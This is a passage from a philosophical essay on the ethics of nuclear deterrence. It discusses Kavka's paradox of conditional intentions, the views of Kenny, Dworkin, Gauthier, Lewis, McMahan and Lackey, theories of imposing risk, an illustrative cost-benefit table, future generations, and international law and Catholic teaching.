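3. If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

The philosophers Kavka calls Traditionalists keep the Wrongful Intentions Principle and conclude that it would be wrong for N to form the intention. "Retaliators", chiefly David Gauthier, also keep the principle but conclude that carrying out the threat would be acceptable. Kavka restricts the principle so that it doesn't cover intentions like N's.

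In a 1983 pastoral letter, the Catholic bishops of the United States seemed to want to hold all three claims. They strongly doubted that any use of nuclear weapons could be justified and ruled out even intending an indiscriminate or disproportionate use, yet they accepted deterrence as a temporary step towards disarmament. Kavka accused them of ignoring the inconsistency, though he thought this understandable because the letter had to satisfy many factions and respect the pope's own limited approval of deterrence.

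*Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), a note in the journal *Theological Studies*, sets out the charge formally. The bishops appear to accept four claims that cannot all be true. The first two are that using the weapons as threatened is impermissible, and that if using them that way is impermissible, so is intending to. Together these imply that the intention is impermissible. The other two are that maintaining deterrence is permissible, and that if it is, so is intending to use the weapons as threatened. Together these imply that the intention is permissible.

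James Sterba, one of the Traditionalists, suggested that the bishops might be able to support deterrence without intending anything they had condemned. They had not condemned every use of nuclear weapons, so deterrence might rest on intending only a limited strike against military targets. *Nuclear Deterrence* rejects this reading because the bishops doubted that such a strike would stay limited, and they did not ask the government to retarget all the weapons whose use would be disproportionate.

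The note's own solution is to deny D → I. A government can keep its weapons and make vague threats without having decided what it would do, and its enemies will still be afraid to test it. But officials who spend decades threatening to retaliate may find it almost natural to do so, and the note describes them as living in a "proximate occasion of sin", the Catholic term for circumstances that make wrongdoing likely.

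That defence succeeds only if vague threats deter well enough. If they do, the United States was not in N's situation, and the bishops were consistent. If deterrence required a settled intention to destroy cities, Kavka's charge stands.

### Kenny on being ready to kill

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that making an intention to do wrong conditional cannot excuse it. It is wrong to intend to imprison someone whatever happens, but fine to intend to imprison them if a court convicts them. The condition matters only because imprisoning a convicted person is permissible. If no circumstances could make an act right, it is still wrong to intend to do it only under certain conditions.

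Kenny also describes an exchange in *The Times* in 1983. A journalist reported the argument, attributed to the theologian Gerard Hughes, that an intention might be innocent if it was the only way to be sure of never having to act on it. Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation they are certain will never arise. Because deterrence isn't certain to work, the intention to act is real.

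Kenny was wrong to think Butler's reply decisive. As Kavka points out, the case for forming the intention requires only that deterrence be likely enough to work, not that it be certain to. Butler shows that the deterrer has a real intention, but not that having it is wrong, unless one already accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

Kenny's better argument concerns the people who operate the weapons. A country cannot have the power to retaliate unless particular people are willing to use it. Everyone in the chain of command must be ready to massacre millions of civilians if ordered to, however much they hope the order never comes. Kenny regards the military as an honourable profession, and finds it horrible that a good serviceman should now have to be willing to commit murder. He accepts that this willingness may fall short of an intention, but he sees no moral difference, because no one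 may hold open the option of doing something absolutely wrong.

This willingness exists now, whether or not an attack ever comes. Kavka could say that it is worth accepting, just as it would be right for N's leader to become vengeful. But N's leader gives up his own virtue, whereas real leaders train thousands of other people to be willing to kill. Daniel Farrell thinks the policy is wrong because its supporters morally corrupt the people who have to implement it, as Pustoszkin explains in *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a recent Polish paper on the debate.

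### Spitting and the gunman

Other Traditionalists defend the principle with everyday examples. Douglas Lackey imagines someone who intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority they meet, but who is unlikely ever to meet one. The intention is plainly wrong, even though the person will almost certainly never act on it.

Kavka agrees, but replies that this intention does no one any good, whereas N's prevents a catastrophe. He changes the example to make it a fairer test. Suppose your family hates the minority and will massacre many of its members if any of them approaches you. Members of the minority are not easily frightened by violence, but they would stay away if they expected you to spit at them. They have spies who would probably notice if you were pretending. Only a real intention to spit will keep them away, and Kavka thinks it is permissible for you to form it.

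He is probably right about that, but it doesn't help N much. The intended wrong is now trivial compared with the harm the intention prevents, while N intends a massacre. The people who might be spat at are also the people the intention protects. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) defends the Traditionalist view but still allows threats of this kind, where threatening someone is the best way to keep that same person safe. Enemy civilians are not in that position, or at least not obviously.

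Sterba's example is a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman would rather not shoot, and the threat will probably work, but it is still wrong for him to form the intention to shoot if you refuse. Kavka again adds what the example lacks by supposing that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an emergency operation to save his child's life. Kavka says it is then "no longer clear" that the gunman does wrong in forming the intention.

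The problem with this reply is that the revised gunman threatens the thief, while N threatens innocent people, as the definition of a special deterrent situation requires. A closer parallel would be a gunman who gets the money back by threatening to shoot the thief's daughter. Kavka's premise would allow such a threat if the stakes were high enough and the threat were very likely to work. One may accept that conclusion, but the revised example does not support it.

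### Dworkin's two devices

Lackey also argues that if it would be wrong to retaliate, it would be wrong to build a machine that retaliates automatically, when there is a real chance it will go off. Kavka replies that a machine has no intentions, and that whoever builds it intends only to prevent an attack. He holds that building it is wrong only if the risk is unjustified, and that in N's situation the risk is justified by definition. Dworkin agrees that Lackey's argument begs the question, because anyone who accepts Kavka's conclusion about N should accept the machine too.

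Dworkin makes more progress by comparing two imaginary devices that can each deflect half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator", which Dworkin borrows from Kavka, sends them to targets its owner has chosen in advance, in this case enemy cities. The "bounce-back" device can only return missiles to where they came from. If the enemy keeps many of its missiles near cities, both devices could put the same number of civilians in danger. A consequentialist would then see no difference between them in that respect, but Dworkin thinks the bounce-back device is permissible and the autoretaliator is not.

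The autoretaliator protects its owner *by* putting civilians at risk, whereas with the bounce-back device the risk to civilians is a side effect. If the enemy made its civilians safer by dispersing the population of its cities, the owner of the autoretaliator would need to find a new way to endanger them, or the threat would be empty. If the enemy made them safer by moving its missiles into the desert, the owner of the bounce-back device would not need to do anything.

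Dworkin objects to the builder's plan because it depends on civilians being in danger. The objection holds even if nobody has resolved to kill. Once the autoretaliator is running, nobody has to decide anything, and its builder may sincerely hope that it never retaliates.

Dworkin admits that the bounce-back device raises its own difficulties. He feels bound to allow a device that would send the missiles to Switzerland, since ordinary citizens of the attacking country are no more responsible for the attack than the Swiss are. He also leaves open whether one may send back a missile aimed at a town of 80,000 people if it came from a city of 8 million. So even if using civilians as a means is a special wrong, the number of people at risk must matter too.

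Kavka accepts that the owner of the bounce-back device may be the better person, but denies that the owner of the autoretaliator acts wrongly. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, he says, you may throw it out of the window even though it might injure passers-by. But you would be just as safe if the street were empty, so throwing the dynamite is like using the bounce-back device. The equivalent of the autoretaliator would be to take a passer-by hostage until someone defused the dynamite.

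Dworkin also says that we would never accept an institution that caused as many deaths as car accidents do if it caused them by aiming at people. Kavka answers that we already accept one such institution, the family. Parents deliberately injure thousands of children every year, and we would keep the family even if raising children in state institutions would greatly reduce violent crime. That may be so, but families don't do good by means of child abuse, and they would work better without it.

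A stronger reply is that threatening the enemy's civilians might make them safer. Dworkin thinks a threat against innocent people must be one we could justify to them. Kavka considers a policy of "scrupulous retaliation", under which a country intends to strike only military and economic targets far from cities. If that weaker threat made nuclear war more likely, the enemy's civilians might be in greater danger under it than under a threat to destroy their homes, and they would then have little reason to object to the harsher threat.

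Dworkin considers a similar argument, that nuclear deterrence might benefit Soviet citizens by making conventional war much less likely. He knows of no evidence that this benefit outweighs the risk. He also thinks that one may justify a threat to people as being for their own good only if they belong to one's own moral community. This last point seems doubtful, since it is not clear why people should be worse off for being foreign. But the lack of evidence is a serious problem for anyone defending the threat. If the threatening country disarmed, it would eliminate the risk from its own weapons, so the threat leaves the enemy's civilians better off only if it makes other dangers much smaller.

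### Gauthier and the toxin puzzle

Gauthier denies that carrying out the threat would be a mistake. His argument is about rationality, but the moral question has the same structure if N's aims are good and urgent enough. In 1984 he argued that we should assess an intention and the act that follows from it together, as parts of one policy. On this view, if it was rational to adopt the policy of retaliating, it is rational to retaliate, even though retaliating now does more harm than good. Otherwise rational agents could never form the intentions they need. He added that agents who do retaliate will achieve more of their aims on average, because they deter more attacks.

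This view is appealing partly because, in ordinary punishment, carrying out one threat makes the next more credible, but N will have no later threat to make credible. Kavka also denies that a trait is rational whenever it is beneficial. If an eccentric billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some irrational habit, it might be rational to acquire the habit, but the habit would still be irrational.

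In Kavka's best-known objection, another rich eccentric offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. You therefore have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you have no reason to carry it out. Kavka concludes that it can be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to act on, so Gauthier's principle is false.

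The example also illustrates how hard it is for good leaders to form the intention to retaliate. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, so it is hard to see how you could intend to. Gauthier answered that a rational person who has formed the intention should drink it.

That answer is less strange than it sounds, but one can accept it and still think it irrational to retaliate. Someone who drinks the toxin is ill for a day but a million dollars richer, which is better than never having formed the intention, whereas someone who retaliates for the destruction of their country has already lost everything the intention was meant to protect. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, notes that by 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind, and held that a rational person would not carry out an apocalyptic threat even if making it had been a good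 bet. Gauthier concluded that a rational person could not sincerely intend to carry it out either.

### Keeping the deterrer rational and good

Kroon disagrees with both Gauthier's later view and Kavka's claim that good leaders would have to corrupt themselves. He thinks rational and good people can form the intention to retaliate because they have emotions. A leader imagines the country destroyed despite everything she did to prevent it, and the thought makes her so angry that, while imagining it, she decides to retaliate. She knows retaliating would be pointless, but she and the enemy both know she might do it. She therefore keeps the weapons and avoids lengthy reviews or delays that would make them hard to use.

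On this account the leader doesn't need re-education. A person can be rational without being disposed to act rationally in every possible circumstance. Most of us are rational now, even though Alzheimer's disease would make us irrational. Kroon says that if deterrence fails and the leader retaliates, she has been rationally unlucky. He also thinks such threats are less believable when they protect an ally, because people feel less vengeful on behalf of others. That was a problem for the American promise to defend Western Europe.

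It is a realistic picture of how a decent person might come to make a terrible threat. But the leader's state of mind looks more like a belief that she may lose her temper than an intention. Kroon anticipates this objection and replies that the threat would still be serious and would still deter. Even so, a leader who removes delays has deliberately made it easier for her anger to lead to mass killing, and her otherwise good character doesn't show that she was right to do so.

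Pustoszkin tries to keep all the claims in the puzzle, including the Wrongful Intentions Principle, by distinguishing several intentions that other writers treat as one. A leader can intend to deter, intend to retaliate, or intend to *have* the intention to retaliate. Pustoszkin proposes that an intention has the same moral status as what it aims at, so intending to deter is good because deterring is good, and intending to retaliate is wrong because retaliating is wrong. The status of intending to have the intention is unclear, and probably depends on what the leader ends up doing. Whether the leader later retaliates doesn't affect whether it was rational to adopt the policy, just as later deciding to go kayaking instead doesn't make it irrational to have bought a theatre ticket.

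The weak point is that the leader has to deter the enemy by some means. Kenny had already answered the claim that NATO intended only to prevent an attack, saying that prevention was the purpose and the threat of retaliation was the means. People intend their means as well as their ends. Pustoszkin accepts that a leader who deters by straightforwardly intending to retaliate is neither moral nor rational. The leader who escapes criticism is bluffing or hasn't decided whether to retaliate. But then deterrence doesn't depend on a real intention to retaliate, and the leader is not in N's situation.

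### Lewis on real deterrence

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka about N but thought the example had done nothing but harm to public debate. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) says that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong without contradiction. He adds that we can judge the person in more than one way, and that only someone who had to send that person to Heaven or Hell would need a single verdict. If America's missile crews were in N's situation, for example, they would be both great patriots and "evil beyond imagining".

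Lewis compares this with a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in return for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis says a Christian should reply that the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation, rather than puzzle over which you are. He thinks the story of N is just as unreal. In it, N's leader knows that retaliation would achieve nothing. A real president would know that there had been many explosions, but would know much less about who had survived, what the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Lewis concludes that officers need only intend to counterattack if it would be right, and on no larger scale than would be right, because that intention is frightening enough to deter anyone.

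If the officers do intend useless revenge, Lewis thinks they are wrong to do so, because the intention is dangerous and unnecessary for deterrence. Either way, it is never right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

This solution depends on what one thinks makes retaliation wrong. Lewis accepts that a counterattack would massacre vast numbers of people who were victims of their own government, and says that it might still be the right choice under such uncertainty. For Kenny it would be murder whether or not it was useful, so the officers' ignorance would not justify it. Lewis solves the puzzle for people who let consequences decide in extreme cases, but not for absolutists.

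British practice shows how hard it is to tell whether a state intends to retaliate. Each new prime minister writes secret "letters of last resort", which Pustoszkin mentions, for use if a nuclear attack kills both the prime minister and a deputy. The letters include orders for a submarine armed with nuclear weapons, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister's term ends. Neither an enemy nor the crew who would have to obey the orders can know whether they call for retaliation.

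Kavka suggests that a group intends to do something in certain circumstances if it can do it, has plans to do it, and probably would. On this account, a nation could intend to retaliate even if every citizen secretly opposed retaliation, so long as enough of them would follow orders because they thought everyone else supported it. Whether Britain intends to retaliate could then depend on a letter that only its author has read. Kavka concludes that nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence is a special deterrent situation, and that the restricted version of the Wrongful Intentions Principle doesn't condemn nuclear deterrence in either case.

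### Which kinds of building the objection reaches

Kavka is right that an intention isn't automatically wrong because the act would be. The toxin puzzle shows that the rationality of an intention can differ from that of the act, and the revised spitting example shows that the same is true of morality when the wrong is minor. His defence of threatening the innocent is much weaker, because his examples involve threats against the guilty, threats that protect the people threatened, or dangers that are only side effects. The better objection to deterring an enemy by threatening its cities is Dworkin's, that the plan works only as long as innocent people are in danger.

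Both this objection and the Wrongful Intentions Principle apply to building a dangerous capability only if its protective effect depends on a threat of wrongful use. Not every weapon depends on such a threat. Kenny accepts that using nuclear weapons to intercept missiles or as depth charges against submarines would not be wrong in itself. A country that could protect itself by threatening only those uses would intend nothing wrong, although Kenny doubts that such threats would be enough to deter.

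Neither objection applies to the vaccine laboratory or the AI company as long as they threaten nobody. This can change even if what they have built stays the same. For example, if the laboratory's government announced that it would release the virus on any country that attacked it, both objections would apply to that policy.

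## Building a weapon without intending to use it

A government could build nuclear weapons, frighten its enemies with them, and be determined never to fire them. The Wrongful Intentions Principle then gives no reason to object. But the government can't be sure that nobody will ever fire the weapons, and the people they might kill have had no say in the matter.

### Bluffing and deterrence by possession alone

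A state might deter its enemies without any wrongful intention in two ways. Its leaders could bluff by threatening to retaliate when they have secretly decided not to, or they could rely on possession alone, keeping the weapons without deciding whether to use them. Dworkin defines possession alone strictly, requiring the state to make it clear that it has no definite plans rather than leave others to guess.

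Possessing a weapon can deter an enemy because the enemy can't rule out retaliation. McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, called this "existential" deterrence, and Kenny largely accepts the idea. Kenny says that neither we nor our enemies know whether we would retaliate. A president can't know what a successor would do, or even what he himself would order in a crisis.

Kenny also thinks it is consistent to keep a deterrent that one would never use, since retaliating can't make a failed deterrent succeed. But a state can't safely announce such a policy, because an enemy who believed the announcement might no longer be afraid.

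Kenny objected that a weapon deters only if there are people ready to fire it. The crews really are prepared to fire, so a leader who is bluffing has to deceive them too. McMahan adds that an attempt to bluff at every level would soon leak, and that no politician could win an election by promising to bluff. Voters who support a nuclear deterrent are therefore authorising their leaders to use it, even if one of those leaders has privately resolved not to.

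Dworkin defends the leader who bluffs, arguing that the crews intend only to obey orders and that the leader is not willing to harm anyone innocent. The first point is weak, since the crews know what the order would be and practise carrying it out. The second is better, because a leader who would never give the order is surely less to blame than one who would, even if both rely on the same crews.

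Kenny proposed that the West keep a few nuclear submarines, but that everyone who operated them have standing orders never to accept a command to fire at cities or at military targets near them. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, Lackey (1986) found this strange because officers whose only job was to look after nuclear weapons would have to learn to refuse orders to fire them, even from the president. Each American submarine carried about 200 warheads, and Lackey expected such training to break down in a crisis.

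Lackey thinks Kenny accepts this danger because his ethics is agent-centred, meaning that each person's duty is not to be a murderer. In a world-centred ethics, the goal is to have as few murders as possible, so the important question about a bluff, a sincere threat or a silent arsenal is how likely the weapons are to go off. McMahan argues that deontologists should care about that likelihood too.

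### McMahan's replacement for the argument from intention

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan accepts two premises of the argument from wrongful intention, that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons as a deterrer threatens to, and that every real deterrent involves an intention to use them that way. He disputes the remaining premise, that even a conditional intention to do wrong is wrong.

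If the ban on intending to use the weapons isn't absolute, good enough consequences can outweigh it, and a defender of deterrence can say that peace justifies a bad intention. If the ban is absolute, McMahan argues, then maintaining a successful deterrent is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, because no absolute ban is weaker than another. Hardly anyone believes the two are equally wrong. The American bishops accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, but they would not have accepted the burning of cities on any conditions.

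Dworkin replies that two acts can both be forbidden even if one is much worse. Firing a six-chamber revolver at a baby is wrong whether the gun holds five bullets or six, but anyone forced to choose should choose five. That seems right, and it makes the absolute version less absurd than McMahan suggests. But McMahan also gives two examples that don't depend on how wrong the intention is.

In the first, a hostile nuclear power threatens two small countries, Sinceria and Incertia. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if it attacks. Incertia's leaders have heard the argument from intention, so they deliberately avoid deciding, though they know they might retaliate under pressure. Their enemy senses the hesitation and is more likely to attack them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1 percent for Sinceria and 10 percent for Incertia, and that Sinceria would certainly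 retaliate while Incertia would do so half the time. Sinceria then has a 1 percent chance of using nuclear weapons and Incertia has a 5 percent chance, yet by the argument from intention only Sinceria is doing wrong.

The second example is a head of state who alone can release the weapons and is certain never to do so. Bluffing until the end of the leader's term would almost certainly prevent a nuclear attack, and a referendum would then decide what happened to the weapons. The argument implies that this policy is wrong because the officers who would carry out an order intend to obey it, but McMahan thinks the leader has a duty to bluff.

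The examples suggest that the usual moral problem with deterrence is the risk that someone will use the weapons. McMahan therefore replaces the premise about intention with the premise that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something that would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks having such a thing done in one's name. A person can risk doing something on purpose without yet intending to do it. For example, a man with a violent temper who buys a gun risks killing someone, even if he has no plan to.

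This principle covers cases that the argument from intention misses. A state that has decided nothing still runs the risk, and so does one whose present leader is bluffing but whose next leader may not be. McMahan notes that the principle also implies that citizens should not support a deterrent that only their leader knows is a bluff, because as far as they know the threat is real. The principle isn't absolute, since a state may keep its weapons if giving them up would have far worse expected consequences. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the size of the risk.

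McMahan's principle concerns deliberate wrongdoing by one's own side. It doesn't cover theft of the weapon or a faulty warning system, so objecting to those dangers requires a more general view about exposing people to risk.

### Lackey on people who never agreed to the risk

Lackey first attacked deterrence on utilitarian grounds, by counting lives. He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a nuclear attack on a United States that had disarmed. By this measure, deterrence is better only if war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe that it was.

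Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, adds an objection that doesn't depend on this estimate, which is that nuclear deterrence endangered people who had not chosen it. The five states that practised it at the time had 1.6 billion people, a third of the world's population. The other two thirds were also in danger, since a large nuclear war might block out sunlight and ruin harvests everywhere.

One could answer that everyone exposes other people to danger without asking them, for example by driving. Lackey compares the two dangers by supposing that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers kill 20,000 other people a year. At that rate, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many people. Lackey doubts that anyone can honestly expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe.

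The risk from driving is also reciprocal, since most people endangered by cars also drive or ride in them. According to the legal theorist George Fletcher, whom Lackey cites, it is unfair to impose a risk on people who can't impose a similar one in return. Countries without nuclear weapons can't do so, and the nuclear powers try hard to keep them from getting such weapons. Lackey also denies that the United States deserves some credit for never launching a preventive nuclear war, since drivers earn no credit for staying sober.

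The appeal to reciprocity is a little strange, because it implies that deterrence would be fairer if more countries had the bomb. Outsiders may also gain from deterrence if it prevents a world war that would have killed them. Lack of consent can't be the whole objection either, because a government that needed the agreement of everyone it endangered could hardly build a dam or an airport.

### When it is wrong to expose people to a risk

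Philosophers have given three main accounts of when it is wrong to impose a risk, and an invented case shows how they differ. A country of 10 million people builds a nuclear weapon that it will never intentionally use. An invasion would kill 100,000 of its citizens, and having the weapon lowers the chance of an invasion by one percentage point, which saves 1,000 lives on average. But there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an accident with the weapon will kill all 100,000 people in a town just over the border in a neutral country, or 100 people on average.

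On the simplest account, only expected harm and expected benefit matter. Building the weapon is permissible because the expected benefit, 1,000, is greater than the expected harm, 100. The account also treats a small chance of many deaths as no worse or better than the certainty of a few. Lackey defends this with a story about a dictator who holds 100 prisoners. The dictator can either execute one of them, chosen by lot, or draw a number from 0 to 99 and execute all of them if it is 54. Each prisoner has a 1 percent chance of dying either way, and so has little reason to prefer one lottery to the other. But the expected-harm account leaves out that the townspeople bear the danger while others get the protection.

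On another account, people have rights against risk. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If any chance counts, lighting a gas stove violates the neighbours' rights. If only actual harm counts, someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger's head does the stranger no wrong when the chamber is empty. Judith Jarvis Thomson saw that a right against *high* risks raises the question of how high. A risk of one in 1,000 is far greater than the risk from a neighbour's stove, so this account probably forbids the weapon, but it provides no principled threshold. Nozick considered allowing risky acts if the people who do them compensate their victims, but compensation couldn't help a town that the weapon had destroyed.

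On the remaining account, a country may build the weapon only if it could justify the risk to each person exposed to it. T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known moral theory of this kind, and Dworkin applies a similar test to deterrent threats. Each resident of the town faces a one-in-1,000 chance of death and gains nothing, while the weapon lowers each citizen of the armed country's chance of death by only one in 10,000. The residents' objection is therefore ten times stronger than any citizen's reason for wanting the weapon, so the country is not permitted to build it.

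The answer changes if the danger instead falls evenly on the country's own people. Each citizen then faces an added risk of one in 100,000 and avoids a risk ten times as large, so everyone has a reason to accept the weapon. This fits the idea that a state may impose risks on its own citizens for their own benefit that it may not impose on foreigners.

But comparing people one by one ignores how many people benefit. If the armed country had a billion people, and each became safer by one in 10,000, the weapon would save 100,000 lives on average. The town would still face an expected loss of 100 lives, and its residents would still have the strongest individual complaint. It is hard to believe that their complaint should be decisive regardless of how many people the weapon protects. The test explains Lackey's objection better than the other accounts do, but it needs some way to take numbers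 of people into account.

### Working out the balance

A government deciding whether to build a weapon has to estimate how much harm it would prevent and how much it could cause through accidents, theft, misuse by a later government, and other states arming in response. A simple balance subtracts these four expected harms from the harm prevented. The numbers below are all invented and cover 30 years.

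| Item | Illustrative estimate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Chance of an attack killing 10 million falls from 5% to 1% | 400,000 saved |
| Accident, including a false alarm | 0.5% chance of 10 million deaths | 50,000 |
| Theft | 0.1% chance of 1 million deaths | 1,000 |
| Misuse by a successor | 1% chance of 10 million deaths | 100,000 |
| Arming by others | 0.5% added chance of a war killing 20 million | 100,000 |
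| Balance | 400,000 − 251,000 | 149,000 saved |

With these numbers, building the weapon saves lives on balance. If the chance of misuse by a successor is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, expected deaths from misuse rise to 300,000, and building it leads to a net loss of 51,000 lives. The break-even point is about 2.5 percent. No one can predict the character of a country's rulers over three decades precisely enough to distinguish a 2 percent chance of misuse from a 3 percent chance.

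Nuclear planners have not had reliable figures for the risk that deterrence will fail. Dworkin quotes a State Department official who, after hearing years of talk about calculated risk, said, "I have never seen a calculation." *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2012) points out that no one can measure the danger from experience, because no one has experience of deterrence breaking down, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the safeguards. It compares the officials in charge with the regulators before the 2008 financial crisis and the Japanese reactor accidents, who tolerated risks they could have foreseen and prevented.

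Kenny objects that such calculations treat war like a storm or a flood. In his example, someone thinks that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as communist domination, that disarming would make domination virtually certain, and that deterrence carries only a 1 percent risk of war. On those figures deterrence is ten times better, but part of that 1 percent depends on what one's own government would decide to do. The risk in the row for a successor's misuse also depends partly on the government's own decision, since it can't control its successors but can decide whether to leave them the weapon.

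Lackey thinks Kenny is too quick to give up on probabilities. A critic who says only that nuclear war would be terrible has no answer to someone who believes that disarming would make it more likely. Lackey would rather dispute that estimate directly. This seems the better approach, even if all anyone can establish is which estimates matter most.

### Refusing to build when the balance is positive

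Someone who believes in moral constraints can accept every number in the table and still refuse to build the weapon. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* makes this point with a version of the surgeon case. Doctors may not take healthy people's kidneys to save the sick, and a duty to defend a country might likewise not justify the only means of defending it.

The comparison is inexact because the surgeon cuts someone open on purpose, while the builder in the table intends no harm to anyone. Kenny himself says that a murderous policy must end at once, but a dangerous one may continue unless the alternatives are safer. A believer in constraints who refuses to build therefore needs a constraint on risk, such as McMahan's. The 100,000 expected deaths from a successor's misuse would then have a special status, because the state would be killing in its citizens'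 name. On this view, a government must not accept a 1 percent chance of committing a massacre to make its own people safer.

The same person might allow building a weapon in other circumstances. If the weapon could only shoot down missiles, no successor could use it for a massacre. If the people it endangered were the same people it protected, they might reasonably agree to it. And a constraint that can be overridden when enough is at stake might allow even the weapon in the table if an attack would kill 100 million people rather than 10 million, because building it would then save 4 million lives on average instead of 400,000.

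Absolutists have more difficulty because, as Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, absolute moral rules are hard to apply to acts that only *might* break them. An absolute ban on killing the innocent would forbid driving if it covered every act with some chance of killing them, and would hardly ever apply if it covered only acts that are certain to kill. A ban on acts with more than, say, a 1 percent chance of killing someone would allow a government to build five weapons that each have a 0.9 percent chance of killing innocent people, although together they have a 4.4 percent chance of killing someone.

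Hardin (1986), in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, sees the problem as a general one for moral theories that judge actions by their kind. A nuclear war could be so bad that it is hard to care more about the character of anyone's acts than about preventing the war. But that does not by itself favour building nuclear weapons, since they could cause the same outcome.

### Future generations and extinction

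A nuclear war might kill everyone. McMahan acknowledges in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that most scientists in the 1980s thought this unlikely, but even a small chance of it would outweigh the weapon's net benefit. If building the weapon added a one-in-10,000 chance of a war that killed all 8 billion people alive, it would add 800,000 expected deaths. That is more than five times the net benefit in the table, without counting people who would have been born later.

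Whether to count future people is controversial. People who never exist can't suffer or complain, so one could say that extinction is bad only for those who die in it. But life under Soviet rule would be a misfortune for whoever had to live it. A defender of deterrence might conclude that concern for future people is a reason to risk war for their freedom.

McMahan answers with an argument from Derek Parfit. If the Soviet Union came to dominate the world, different people would meet and have children, and even couples who would have married anyway would conceive at different times. After a few generations, no one alive would have existed otherwise. If their lives were worth living, Soviet rule would not have made them worse off. So any reason to spare future generations from it has to be impersonal, based on how well the world goes rather than on harm to particular people. McMahan thinks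 that, in impersonal terms, the existence of future people with lives worth living matters more than their freedom from Soviet domination, which wouldn't last forever.

McMahan also argues that there is a moral reason to create happy people. It would be wrong to knowingly create a child whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life, and the best explanation is that this would harm the child. If starting a terrible life harms someone, then starting a good one benefits someone, and there is some reason to benefit people.

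The natural reply is that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. McMahan imagines a policy that slightly benefits everyone alive today but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. It too would change who is born, so it would be worse for no one who ever lives, but adopting it still seems wrong.

Many people feel no obligation to have happy children, and McMahan doesn't claim that the reason to do so is strong. That reason also can't explain why extinction seems so much worse than failing to settle a second planet, which might leave just as many possible people unborn. McMahan argues that extinction is worse because it would also end human culture and take away much of the point of what people do now. Those losses are enough to make preventing extinction very important, even for someone who doubts that there is any reason to create happy people.

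Kavka defended deterrence with his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which says that when people can rank the probabilities of disasters but can't put numbers on them, they should choose the option most likely to avoid every disaster. He thought deterrence was more likely than disarmament to avoid both nuclear war and Soviet domination. McMahan replies that Kavka's rankings don't establish this, because each policy could lead to either disaster and rankings can't be added up to give a policy's total risk. The principle is also unattractive when people could recover from one disaster but the other might be permanent.

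McMahan's case for unilateral disarmament compares it only with American policy in the 1980s. Another policy might be better than both. Minimal deterrence, for example, would keep only the smallest arsenal able to deter a nuclear attack. A smaller arsenal would make it less likely that a war would end in extinction. But the argument about extinction can also favour having weapons. If a small arsenal prevented other states from fighting a war that might kill everyone, the interests of future generations would be a reason to keep it.

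Later writers disagree about how much deterrence this concern allows. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence—Another Perfect Storm*, argues that continued reliance on large arsenals is indefensible because future generations would be the largest group of victims of a major nuclear war. The political scientist Joseph Nye believes that the living owe future generations a roughly equal chance of survival, and that a reformed "just deterrence" can respect this duty. Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, rejects Nye's view that deterrence can be just and calls for a new strategy to protect humanity from nuclear weapons.

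### Law and religious teaching on possession

International law and Catholic teaching have both moved from judging the use of nuclear weapons towards judging their possession. When the International Court of Justice considered the weapons in 1996, some states argued that merely having them was an unlawful threat. The Court did not agree. It said that possession might suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it held that whether this was an unlawful threat depended on the use a state had in mind, and it declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude the negotiations.

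In July 2017, 122 states, none of which had nuclear weapons, voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession. The United States, Britain and France replied that they would never join. They said the treaty was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which had been essential to keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also denied that the treaty could help create customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. In January 2022, the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to deter aggression and prevent war.

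The popes changed their position over a longer period. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, but not as an end in itself. Kenny reports that in 1983 Cardinal Basil Hume, the leader of the Catholic Church in England and Wales, made this condition stricter by adding that a government that failed to reduce its weapons could expect to lose its citizens' support for its defence policy.

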